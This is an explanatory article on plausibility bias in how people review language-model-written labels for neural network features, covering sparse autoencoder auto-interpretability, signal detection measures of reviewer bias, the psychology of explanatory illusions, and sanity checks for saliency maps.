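# Plausibility bias in human evaluation of neural network explanations

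## Feature labels and the people who review them

Plausibility bias is the tendency to accept a false explanation more often when it is coherent or fluent than when it is equally inaccurate but less coherent or fluent. Neural networks are the programs behind systems such as ChatGPT. An automatic training process adjusts the millions or billions of numbers that make up a network, and no engineer decides what any single part should do. Researchers in interpretability try to work out what the parts do and describe them in ordinary language. Since 2023, they have used other language models to do much of the writing. The descriptions are usually in good English, but they may not be true. A person who checks one often reads it next to some evidence and decides whether it fits.

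### How a language model labels a feature

A neuron is the simplest part to describe. It combines the numbers it receives from other units and outputs one number, its activation. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every neuron has an activation at every token. If a neuron's activation is high on "Wednesday" and zero on nearly everything else, "days of the week" is a fair first guess at what it responds to. Most neurons, however, activate in contexts that have little in common.

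Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to get cleaner units. An SAE is a second network that rewrites the model's internal activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set. At a given layer, the model's state for one token is a list of numbers *x*. The SAE's encoder turns *x* into a much longer list, *f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ), in which each entry is one feature. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder then rebuilds an approximation of *x*, *x̂* = *W*ₔ*f* + *b*ₔ. Training rewards a close copy and penalises using many features at once, so typically fewer than 1% of the entries in *f* are above zero for any input. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied an SAE that expands 3,584 numbers inside Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, into 16,384 features. The word "feature" also covers a neuron, or any other unit or direction whose activation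 researchers treat as one variable.

Features come without names, so a researcher names one by collecting activating examples, which are pieces of text on which the feature is active, and looking for what they share. A feature that activates on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" seems to track mathematics. In another of Kim and colleagues' illustrations, a feature that activates on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" tracks misspellings.

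In 2023 OpenAI gave this job to GPT-4, which wrote and scored explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. The vast majority scored poorly, though more than 1,000 reached at least 0.8 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Researchers have since applied the method to SAE features and made it far cheaper. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes one version. The model under study first processes 10 million tokens of text while software records where each feature is active. For each feature, a second language model, the explainer, then receives 40 activating examples of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed underneath. It returns a label, a short description of what the feature responds to. For example, given snippets such as "were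 forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", the explainer produced a label about prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often indicating a return or reversal.

The explainer is instructed to summarize the patterns in the examples concisely and need not mention uninformative examples. This prompt encourages it to produce a label even when there is no pattern. Paulo and colleagues expect some features to have no simple description, and they rely on low scores to identify the labels given to these features.

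The score comes from another language model, the scorer, which uses the label to predict activations on further text. The test has three common forms. In detection, the scorer judges whether the feature activates anywhere in an excerpt. In fuzzing, some tokens are marked, and the scorer judges whether they match the label. In simulation, the scorer predicts an activation for every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and true values. The same label can score very differently on different forms. Paulo and colleagues found that a label about verbs that link a subject to additional information scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The label described the right kind of word but was too vague about the sentences in which that word activates the feature.

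A high score can also come from the way the test items are built. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a public website that displays features and their labels. The site crops activating examples around the strongest token, so the token that should be marked tends to be in the middle. A rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the centre token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, where 0.5 is guessing. The language-model scorers reached 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the site's code. The scorers were probably reading the labels, because they rarely agreed with the rule in the few items where it gave the wrong answer. Even so, a high score on this test is weak evidence that a label is correct, since the test can be passed without the label.

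That is one reason to involve people, but there are often too many labels for them to read. Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing labels costs about $200 per million features, but reading them is slow. A typical SAE has 16,384 to 262,144 features, according to Kim and colleagues. At an optimistic one minute per label, reading them all would take 273 hours for the smallest of these SAEs and about 4,400 hours, more than two years of full-time work, for the largest. Researchers who check by hand usually look at about a hundred labels, which is 0.04% of the larger set. They then apply their judgment of the sample to all the labels nobody read, so any bias in that judgment carries over to the whole set.

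### What a reviewer can judge

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model does. Reviewers can easily confuse the two, but an explanation can have either one without the other. They give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but incorrect explanation of the program's reasoning. The judge might be better off with no explanation. Researchers had already found this problem in saliency maps, which are heat maps over an image that can look sensible regardless of what the network has learned.

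Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in testing faithfulness. They reason that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation, so human approval can only measure plausibility. This seems too strong for feature labels. A label implies predictions about which inputs activate the feature, and anyone with the model can measure the activation. A reviewer who writes a new sentence, uses the label to predict the activation and then checks the prediction is testing faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection applies much better to a reviewer who reads a label beside five matching excerpts and finds it reasonable.

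They also ask for degrees of faithfulness in place of a yes or no, and for labels there is a standard way to supply them. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, treat a label as the set of inputs that fit it and define two ratios:

- precision = (inputs that fit the label and activate the feature) ÷ (inputs that fit the label)
- recall = (inputs that fit the label and activate the feature) ÷ (inputs that activate the feature)

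One GPT-2 neuron had the label "days of the week". The neuron did not activate on "Thursday" in a test sentence, which lowers the label's precision. It activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence, which lowers the label's recall. Huang and colleagues sampled 300 of the labels that had scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's test. These labels had a mean precision of 0.64 and a mean recall of 0.50.

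The old test missed so much because it used ten excerpts per neuron, five with the highest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and the label is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label covers is wrong, but the score drops only if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance of that is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

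A human reviewer who sees only activating examples can detect a label's poor recall, because some of the examples will not fit the label. Poor precision means that the label also fits inputs that do not activate the feature, so to detect it the reviewer needs near misses, which resemble the activating examples but leave the feature inactive.

### Four faults

"Wrong label" covers several situations, and people who approve one kind may not be making the same mistake as people who approve another.

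A confabulated label is a fluent description of a pattern that the feature does not follow. Kim and colleagues show features that activate on tokens beginning with "sta". In a hypothetical case, the sampled examples for one such feature might include "state", "statute" and "status", and the explainer might write "legal and governmental vocabulary". This label would read well and fit every example on the screen, but it would be wrong, because "stamp" would activate the feature and "parliament" would not.

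A label can also name the right subject but be too narrow or too broad. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose strongest examples all concern buffers, as in chemistry or computing. A label written from those examples alone was too narrow, because the feature also responds to "buff" and to "Buffy", the television character. It scored 0.74 on detection, while a label written from the whole range of activations scored 0.93. For another feature, the wider sample made the label worse. From the strongest examples, the explainer wrote a clear label about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89. From the wider sample, it wrote a vague label about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54.

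Overly broad labels seem to be the more common problem and are harder to spot. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature that activates on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" appears only after "Hello" in the data, the explainer will probably write "the name Tom", and the scorer will give that label a perfect score. In an informal check, the researchers turned labels into search patterns and compared them with activations. About half of the labels were nearly perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. A reviewer who approves "the name Tom" has accepted a label that is only partly true, and how much that matters depends on what the label is for.

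Some labels describe the inputs that activate a feature but miss its effect on the model's output. OpenAI's researchers pointed out in 2023 that a neuron that activates on full stops might be helping to capitalize the next word or to count sentences, and that their method could not tell which. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) shows a feature that activates on text about competition in business and finance and makes the model more likely to write about war. Both descriptions are accurate, and together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

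The same researchers compared input-based and output-based labels by hand for 100 features. The two labels were similar for 41 features and had no clear relation for 13. For the rest, they complemented each other or the output label was more general. All of these labels had passed automated tests on both the input and output sides, so in the 13 unrelated cases, a reviewer who looked only at inputs would approve a correct label and still have little idea what the feature does. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, treats a description as a hypothesis about either what activates the feature or what the feature contributes to the model's generated text, and calls for a different test in each case.

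Finally, a feature may have no coherent pattern to describe. Kim and colleagues put such features in a category called "Noisy Activation". They attribute this fault to the SAE, whereas a missed word pattern or topic is the explainer's fault and might be fixed with a better prompt. Any definite label for a noisy feature is false and could also be called confabulation. But explainers often write something closer to "various nouns in different contexts", which is so vague that it is hard to call either true or invented.

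Of these faults, only the false pattern is clearly confabulation. Researchers who report how many "bad" labels reviewers accepted need to specify which faults they counted.

A label can have none of these four problems and still fail to distinguish its feature from others. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 features that human experts had labelled and found that 101 of them, across 18 layers of two models, had the label "plural nouns". Approving such a label is not the kind of error discussed here, but the label is less informative to the reviewer than it appears.

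### Measuring the bias

To measure plausibility bias one needs labels that are known to be false, in two versions. Some are fluent and some clumsy, and the two groups must be equally wrong, ideally because each false claim appears once in each wording. The false acceptance rate *F* is the share of faulty labels that a reviewer approves. The bias is then

bias = *F*(fluent) − *F*(clumsy).

A reviewer who approves labels at random accepts half of each group and has a bias of zero. A reviewer who approves nearly every label also has a bias of zero if wording doesn't affect their decisions. Both accept many false labels, so a high false acceptance rate alone doesn't show that good prose misled a reviewer.

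Signal detection theory, which psychologists use in the study of perception and memory, separates the ability to discriminate from the readiness to say yes. On the account in *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning*, each item produces an impression of some strength, and the person answers "yes" when the strength exceeds an internal criterion. Let the hit rate *H* be the share of sound labels that the reviewer approves. Sensitivity is

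*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve, so that *z*(0.5) = 0 and *z*(0.9) = 1.28. Random clicking gives *H* = *F* and a *d*′ of zero. Leniency raises *H* and *F* together and can leave *d*′ where it was.

In a hypothetical review of 100 labels, 40 are faulty, and the reviewer approves 90% of the sound ones and 60% of the faulty ones.

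| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Faulty | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

Of the 78 approved labels, 24 (31%) are faulty, compared with 40% before the review. The review improved the collection only modestly, and the reviewer rejected six sound labels. The reviewer's sensitivity, *d*′, is 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03. A more lenient reviewer with almost the same *d*′ might approve 97% of the sound labels and 80% of the faulty ones.

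Nothing in this table bears on plausibility bias, because it does not record wording. Suppose half of the sound and half of the faulty labels were fluent. Here are two invented reviewers, each of whom produces exactly the totals above:

| | Sound, fluent | Sound, clumsy | Faulty, fluent | Faulty, clumsy | *d*′ fluent | *d*′ clumsy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 29 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 15 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 1.16 | 1.09 |
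| Reviewer B | 27 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 15 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 0.61 | 1.41 |

Both reviewers have a bias of 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.30. Fluency shifts Reviewer A's criterion for approval: A approves fluent labels more readily, whether sound or faulty, but distinguishes sound from faulty labels about equally well in either wording. Reviewer B approves sound labels equally often in either wording but is much worse at spotting faults in fluent ones. Stricter standards for fluent labels would help A, while B needs better evidence, such as near misses.

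Psychologists have debated the same distinction in research on belief bias, the tendency to accept a logical argument because its conclusion is believable. People say "yes" more often to "some addictive things are not cigarettes" than to "some cigarettes are not addictive things". Many researchers concluded that people reason more accurately when the conclusion is unbelievable. *The Neural Correlates of Belief Bias* (Rotello and Heit, 2014) reports that a signal detection analysis pointed instead to a shift in readiness to say yes. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) explains that the apparent difference in accuracy may be an artefact of using linear methods to compare raw acceptance rates. A study of feature labels that reports only *F* for fluent and clumsy falsehoods can show that a bias exists, but researchers also need *H* to identify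 which kind. Even *d*′ assumes that impressions of sound and faulty labels vary equally widely, which researchers can check if reviewers give graded confidence ratings instead of a yes or no.

SAE features have no official description to compare a label with, so researchers must either plant false labels themselves or test labels on fresh text to find which are false. Samples are also small. With 20 faulty labels in each wording, as in the invented example, a bias of 0.30 has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.29. Reviewing a hundred labels, the usual number, would barely be enough to distinguish a bias that large from none.

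## Reasons to expect reviewers to favour coherent explanations

A reviewer who does not measure a feature's activations has to judge the label by how it reads and how well it fits the examples on the screen. If the label makes sense of the examples, the reviewer feels they understand the feature. In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002), the philosopher J. D. Trout argues that this feeling is a poor guide to whether an explanation is good, because bad explanations can produce it and good ones can fail to. Yet both scientists and laypeople use it to decide which explanations to accept. In *Start Making Sense*, Trout gives the example of miasma theory, which blamed disease on foul air and for a time gave people the same satisfaction that the microbial theory of disease gives them now.

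### The feeling of understanding

Trout attributes much of the feeling to overconfidence and to hindsight bias, the tendency to think one knew the answer all along. In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, Ylikoski (2009) objects that Trout cites no studies of how people judge explanations, and that psychologists have disputed whether people have a general bias towards overconfidence. Ylikoski prefers the experiments of Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002), which tested explanatory knowledge directly.

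People often think they understand how things work better than they do, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes an experiment in which Rozenblit and Keil asked participants to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. Participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items. They rated their understanding again after writing the explanations, after trying to answer a diagnostic question and after reading an expert's account. Their ratings fell, often to their surprise. People overestimated their knowledge of facts, film plots and procedures much less, so general overconfidence doesn't easily explain the result.

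Later work has replicated the drop, but it can be small. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, ran three preregistered experiments, two of them with a control group that copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. In the first of these, people who explained a device rated their understanding of it at 3.47 before and 3.11 afterwards, while the control group's ratings fell from 3.56 to 3.37. About half of the drop therefore came from rating the same thing twice. In the other, which also covered topics such as snow and trade, the drop was 0.21 points for the explained topic and 0.15 in the control group. Explaining one device also lowered people's ratings for devices they had not explained, by at least as much. Explaining therefore seems to make people more modest in general, and may not reveal particular gaps in their knowledge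 of the device they explained. Meyers and colleagues left out most of the usual training on the scale, which may have affected the size of the drop.

Label reviewers judge someone else's explanation with evidence in front of them, whereas Rozenblit and Keil's participants judged their own knowledge from memory. The idea most likely to apply to reviewers too is Keil's suggestion, reported by Ylikoski, that people stop looking for information when they feel they understand. This is useful in everyday life, where nobody has time to understand everything, but a reviewer who stops early won't look for counterexamples. For example, a reviewer who feels that "legal and governmental vocabulary" explains "state", "statute" and "status" has no reason to test "stamp", which starts with the same letters but doesn't fit the label.

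People may also answer an easier question than the one they were asked. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. A reviewer asked what a feature does to the model's output could similarly approve a label because it describes what activates the feature.

### Irrelevant detail and first answers

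Psychologists have also tested whether material that adds nothing to an explanation makes people like it more. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) gave people descriptions of psychological phenomena, each followed by a good or a bad explanation. Half of the explanations included neuroscience that was irrelevant to their logic. Adults with no training in the subject, students on a neuroscience course and neuroscience experts all preferred the good explanations. The untrained adults and the students also found explanations more satisfying when they included the irrelevant neuroscience, especially when the explanations were bad.

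Adding neuroscience raised the ratings of bad explanations more than those of good ones, which narrowed the difference between them. This resembles Reviewer B in the earlier example, who was worse at spotting faults in fluent labels. However, Weisberg and colleagues asked how satisfying the explanations were, and a reader can find an explanation satisfying without believing it.

*Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* lists several later studies that also found the effect of the text. In one of them, Fernandez-Duque and colleagues (2015) found that adding brain images made no further difference. Farah and Hook, in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, likewise found little evidence that brain images have undue influence, and pointed out that the 2008 study, sometimes cited for that claim, did not test images. The result about text matters more for feature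 labels, because they are text.

It is doubtful that the bias towards explanations that mention neuroscience extends to explanations of neural networks. In their abstract, quoted on the blog Man Without Qualities, Fernandez-Duque and colleagues conclude that the bias is "specific to neuroscience" and that the field's prestige does not easily account for it. They suspect it comes from a belief that the brain is the best explanation of the mind. If so, a technical-sounding phrase in a feature label should not have the same effect, unless readers hold a similar belief about whatever the phrase mentions.

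Anchoring is a more general effect and fits the reviewer's task better. People's judgments tend to stay close to the first value they consider. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in 1974 in which participants watched a wheel of numbers rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants then said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 for people who had seen 10 and 45 for people who had seen 65, even though they could all see that the number came from a wheel.

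A label that the reviewer reads before the examples could act as an anchor. A reviewer who has just read "legal and governmental vocabulary" will probably accept "status" as a legal word, while one who sees the three words first might notice that they begin with the same letters. Tversky and Kahneman studied anchoring in numerical estimates, so applying it to a label, which is a verbal hypothesis, is an analogy. Researchers could easily test it by asking half of the reviewers to write their own description before they see the label.

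### Intuition in interpretability research

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that a similar bias has already misled their own field. They think researchers relied too heavily on pictures and examples that felt meaningful and too little on hypotheses that could be proved false. A striking picture can make people feel strongly that they understand something, whether or not the picture is accurate, and researchers who inspect pictures by eye can read their own ideas into them, as people do with the inkblots in a Rorschach test. They advise researchers to be more sceptical of a result the more intuitive it feels.

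Leavitt and Morcos support their argument with two case studies. The first is saliency maps, which many researchers adopted before others found that some of the maps hardly changed when the network's learned values were replaced with random ones. The second is single neurons that respond selectively to one category, such as a neuron that tracks sentiment in a model trained to predict text. That neuron attracted a lot of attention, but the network detected sentiment almost as well when other researchers switched it off. Leavitt and Morcos had also trained image networks with a penalty on selective neurons, and found that the networks needed little of this selectivity and that some performed better with less of it. However, another group found that switching off neurons selective for linguistic features did more damage than switching off less selective ones.

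The two cases involve different mistakes. With saliency maps, people accepted explanations that were false, or at least had little to do with the network. The sentiment neuron did track sentiment, but people wrongly assumed that the network depended on it. A reviewer could correctly approve every feature label and still make the second mistake. Leavitt and Morcos did not measure how readers reacted to any of these explanations, so their claim that intuitive appeal caused the errors is an interpretation of the field's history. They do not want researchers to give up intuition, which they call essential for forming hypotheses.

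If people are drawn to plausible explanations, building systems that aim for plausibility is risky. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, make this case with a two-part model. A selector highlights some words in a text, and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. In their invented example, a film reviewer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and is "disappointed" that it is so short. The selector chooses a negative rating because "Iran" often appears in negative texts. But its developers trained it to imitate the highlights people choose, so it passes on "disappointed", and the reader sees a convincing explanation that hides the actual reason.

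Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that whoever gives an explanation may want to persuade, but persuasion is not a goal of the person who receives it. The recipient wants to understand how the system reached its decision, and may then find the reasoning bad. Jacovi and Goldberg call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue because it puts the two in conflict. The same conflict would arise if researchers adjusted an explainer's prompt until reviewers approved more of its labels, since approval would rise whether the labels became more accurate or only better written.

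In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju argued that training on human feedback helps language models produce convincing accounts of their own answers without making those accounts faithful. Their examples came from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and they did not discuss feature labels. The method that Paulo and colleagues described in 2025 scores labels by how well they predict activations, so sounding convincing does not raise a label's score, but it does help when a person makes the final decision by reading the labels.

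### When the reviewer sees what the explainer saw

Reviewers usually see the same top examples as the explainer, so examples that mislead the explainer can also lead a reviewer with no psychological bias to approve a false label.

Suppose that the top examples are misleading for 200 of 1,000 features. The explainer writes a false label for each of the 200, and a careful reviewer approves it because it fits all the examples shown. If a second and a third reviewer see the same examples, all 200 false labels still pass, and the reviewers' agreement looks like confirmation. Suppose instead that each reviewer sees a fresh set of examples for each feature, with an independent 20% chance of being misleading in the same way. One reviewer would then pass 40 of the false labels, and two reviewers who both had to approve would pass 8.

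Fresh examples are not very independent if they also come from the top of the activation range. The strongest examples for Paulo and colleagues' "buffer" feature contained only buffers, and another handful from the top would probably show more of them. Only weaker activations would include "buff" and "Buffy".

Top examples can also be unlike most of what a unit responds to. Leavitt and Morcos repeat Ferenc Huszár's example of a neuron that responds to images of random noise, like the static on an old television. A method that constructs the "optimal" image for this neuron may produce a plain grey square. Anyone who saw only the square would describe the neuron wrongly, however good their judgment.

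Reviewers may also trust a coherent explanation because they assume that the explainer knows more about the feature than they do. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a 2026 essay, suggests that trust in an authority can lead people to overestimate how much it knows or how deep its explanation is. The explainer usually has no information about the feature beyond the excerpts and activation strengths in its prompt.

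### Patterns that fit by chance

The explainer can also find a pattern where there is none. Imagine a noisy feature whose activating examples have nothing in common, so that they are in effect random excerpts. Many simple patterns, such as "mentions a person" or "contains a number", might each fit 30% of random excerpts. The chance that one particular pattern fits all five examples is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. But the explainer is free to choose any pattern that works. If *q* is the chance that one pattern fits and there are *N* independent candidates, the chance that at least one fits is

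1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*.

With 1,000 candidates, this comes to 91%. The table shows how the result depends on the number of examples and how many of them the pattern must fit.

| Examples | Pattern must fit | Chance for one pattern | Chance that at least one of 1,000 fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | all 5 | 0.24% | 91% |
| 10 | all 10 | 0.0006% | 0.6% |
| 10 | at least 8 | 0.16% | 80% |
| 40 | at least 24 | 0.008% | 8% |

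More examples make a false pattern much less likely, but permission to ignore a few of them undoes much of the benefit. With ten examples, leaving out two raises the chance of a false pattern from 0.6% to 80%. Paulo and colleagues' prompt allows the explainer to ignore some examples, though having 40 of them still offers good protection. A reviewer who sees only five of those examples has much less protection.

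The numbers are only illustrative. Real patterns overlap, so 1,000 of them count as fewer than 1,000 independent tries. Narrower patterns are also less likely to match by chance. If each pattern fits 10% of excerpts, the chance that at least one of 1,000 candidates fits all five examples is about 1%, though with 100,000 candidates it rises to about 63%. Nobody knows how many patterns a language model in effect chooses from, but it can describe a very large number.

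A reviewer sees only the label the explainer chose, not the ones it rejected. If someone had proposed "mentions a person" before looking at the examples, all five would match by chance only about 1 time in 400, so it would be reasonable to approve the label. When the explainer has searched for a label that fits, the same five matches are very weak evidence. Rereading the examples more carefully does not help, because the label was chosen to fit them. Testing the label on five new activating examples would help, because a pattern that matched the first five by chance has only a 0.24% chance of matching all the new ones.

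The effects of chance patterns and shared examples don't depend on how a label is worded. Reviewers accept a clumsy label that fits five misleading examples as readily as a fluent one that makes the same claim. These problems therefore raise the false acceptance rate without creating plausibility bias. They favour coherence only in that reviewers reject false labels that clash with the examples and accept those that fit.

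### When coherence is good evidence

Favouring coherent explanations is often sensible. A label that captures a real pattern should fit the examples, while most random guesses will not, so a good fit is evidence for the label. The strength of that evidence depends on how easily a false label could also fit. Suppose that 80% of features follow a pattern which the explainer describes correctly, and the other 20% are noise. If a label has to fit at least 24 of 40 examples, a noisy feature has an 8% chance of getting a label that fits, according to the table. About 98% of the labels that fit would then be true. With five examples, 81% would be true, which is only slightly more than the 80% the reviewer could have assumed without checking the fit.

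Clear writing is weaker evidence that an explanation is correct when it comes from a language model than when it comes from a person. People often explain badly what they do not understand, so readers have some reason to trust a clear human explanation, but a language model can write a clear sentence about a pattern that does not exist. The wording of a label can still carry some information. Explainers often give noisy features vague labels such as "various nouns in different contexts", so it is reasonable for reviewers to prefer more specific labels, although this preference misleads them when a specific label is wrong.

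Experts may do better than the participants in these experiments. In Weisberg and colleagues' study, irrelevant neuroscience made explanations more satisfying to students taking a neuroscience course, but not to experts. Someone who has checked many feature labels may similarly know that a label like "the name Tom" is often too broad, and ask what comes before the name.

Expertise does not fully protect against the illusion of explanatory depth, which researchers have found in experts as well as novices, according to *Understanding, fast and shallow*. Ylikoski offers several reasons to expect it among scientists too, as hypotheses to test. Scientists have the same minds as everyone else and little formal training in judging explanations. They also work on questions where no expert answer exists to correct them, and often have to rely on colleagues whose work they cannot assess. Feature labels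 also lack a correct answer to check against, so a reviewer who approves a false one may never find out. Years of reviewing without that feedback may teach a person little about which labels to distrust.

In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) questions whether scientists in general suffer from such illusions. He argues that every scientific explanation is incomplete, and that scientists who treat explanations as provisional and try to refute them know this. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) allows that scientists' understanding may have gaps like laypeople's, but notes that science succeeds anyway because scientists learn to make good use of the understanding they have. Both arguments suggest that a reviewer's working method matters more than their freedom from bias. People in the psychology experiments mostly had no way to test the explanations they read,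 but a researcher with access to the model can test a label.

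## Tests on randomised or altered networks

A researcher with access to a model can test the explanation method as well as its explanations. In a null test, the researcher applies the method to a network that has learned nothing for the method to explain. If the output still looks meaningful, its appearance is poor evidence that a network has learned what the output appears to show. The best-known null tests concern saliency maps, which Leavitt and Morcos used as a case study of misplaced intuition.

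### Saliency maps and random weights

A saliency map colours each pixel of an image by how much it matters to a network's decision. Suppose that a network gives a photograph of a junco, a small bird, a high score for the class "junco". The simplest saliency map is the gradient of that score,

*E*(*x*) = ∂*S*/∂*x*,

where *x* is the image and *S* is the score. For each pixel, it gives the rate at which the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. In a linear model with two inputs, *S* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, the gradient is (*w*₁, *w*₂). The map then consists of the model's own weights, so changing the weights changes the map.

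Plain gradient maps can look noisy, and researchers have developed many variants that look cleaner, but it is less clear how much the cleaner maps depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by randomising networks and checking whether the maps changed.

The first test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back towards the input. The researchers made a new saliency map after each step. For Inception v3, an image classifier, it took 17 steps to remove everything the network had learned. They also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others intact, to see which layers each map depended on. They repeated the tests on smaller networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on Fashion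 MNIST, a similar collection of pictures of clothing.

They compared the maps using four measures. Two were Spearman rank correlations, which rank the pixels of each map by importance and compare the rankings. One correlation kept the signs of the values, which separate pixels that count for the class from pixels that count against it, and the other ignored them. The remaining two measures compare the visual structure of the maps. All four were very close to zero when they compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, so a high value indicates that two maps are alike.

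| Method | How it makes the map | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Rate of change of the score for each pixel | Map changes (pass) |
| GradCAM | Gradient at the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarse region | Map changes (pass) |
| Gradient × input | Gradient multiplied by the pixel's value | Signs change, visible shape remains |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients summed between a blank image and the real one, multiplied by the difference between the two | Signs change, visible shape remains |
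| Guided backpropagation | Gradient with negative values set to zero at each ReLU | Map barely changes (fail) |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | Map barely changes (fail) |

Guided backpropagation failed one test by Adebayo and colleagues, who used a network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. For the same X-ray, the map made with the trained network was virtually indistinguishable from the one made with a copy whose weights were completely random.

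In the maps from gradient × input and integrated gradients, the junco was still recognisable after several steps of randomisation, and the rank correlation without signs reflected this similarity. With signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers became random. The same pixels still looked important, but the maps no longer matched the originals on which pixels counted for the class and which against it, a change that a viewer who merely recognised the bird would miss.

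### Random labels and the digit 0

In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images instead of changing the weights, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 8. They trained a network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images. The network can do this only by memorising, and it does no better than guessing on new images. A method that explains how images relate to their labels should therefore produce very different maps for this network and for one trained on the true labels. If a map of a CT scan stayed the same after the network was trained on random diagnoses, the map could not have explained how the scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

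The gradient and GradCAM maps again changed substantially. But for a handwritten 0, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence, even though the network had learned nothing about what a 0 looks like. In the gradient × input and integrated gradients maps, many values changed sign, but the 0 was still clearly visible. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate ones, but they did not test this with viewers.

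Multiplying the gradient by the input explains much of why the digit remains visible. Background pixels in an MNIST image are zero, so a gradient × input map can be non-zero only where there is ink, and it will look like the digit whatever the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random numbers instead of gradients and confirmed that the input dominates the result.

Guided backpropagation does not multiply by the image, so its maps need another explanation. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a very small network that slides one 3 × 3 filter *w* across an image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Let *a* be 1 where the ReLU is active and 0 where it is not. Away from the borders, the gradient at pixel (*i*, *j*) is

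Σ *a*ᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ *w*ₖₗ, with *k* and *l* each running from −1 to 1.

The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are active. In a uniform area such as a clear sky, the pattern of active ReLUs is the same everywhere, so the gradient is too. At the outline of an object the pattern changes, so the outline shows up in the map. This happens with random filters as well as learned ones. Adebayo and colleagues suggest, more tentatively, that something similar happens in deeper networks.

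Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Its output looked strikingly similar to the guided backpropagation maps. An edge map of a bird photo highlights the bird, which is the part of the image a person would expect the network to use, so it can easily pass for an explanation. The researchers warn of confirmation bias here.

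### Whether the images caused the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that these results may reflect the choice of images as much as the saliency methods. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so the correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and the map for a random network may reasonably do the same. The two maps can therefore match even if the method is sensitive to the network. ImageNet, the collection of photographs used to train Inception v3, has a similar problem because its pictures often show one centred object.

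The task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers use to compare maps. Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to attend to something that a random network would not single out.

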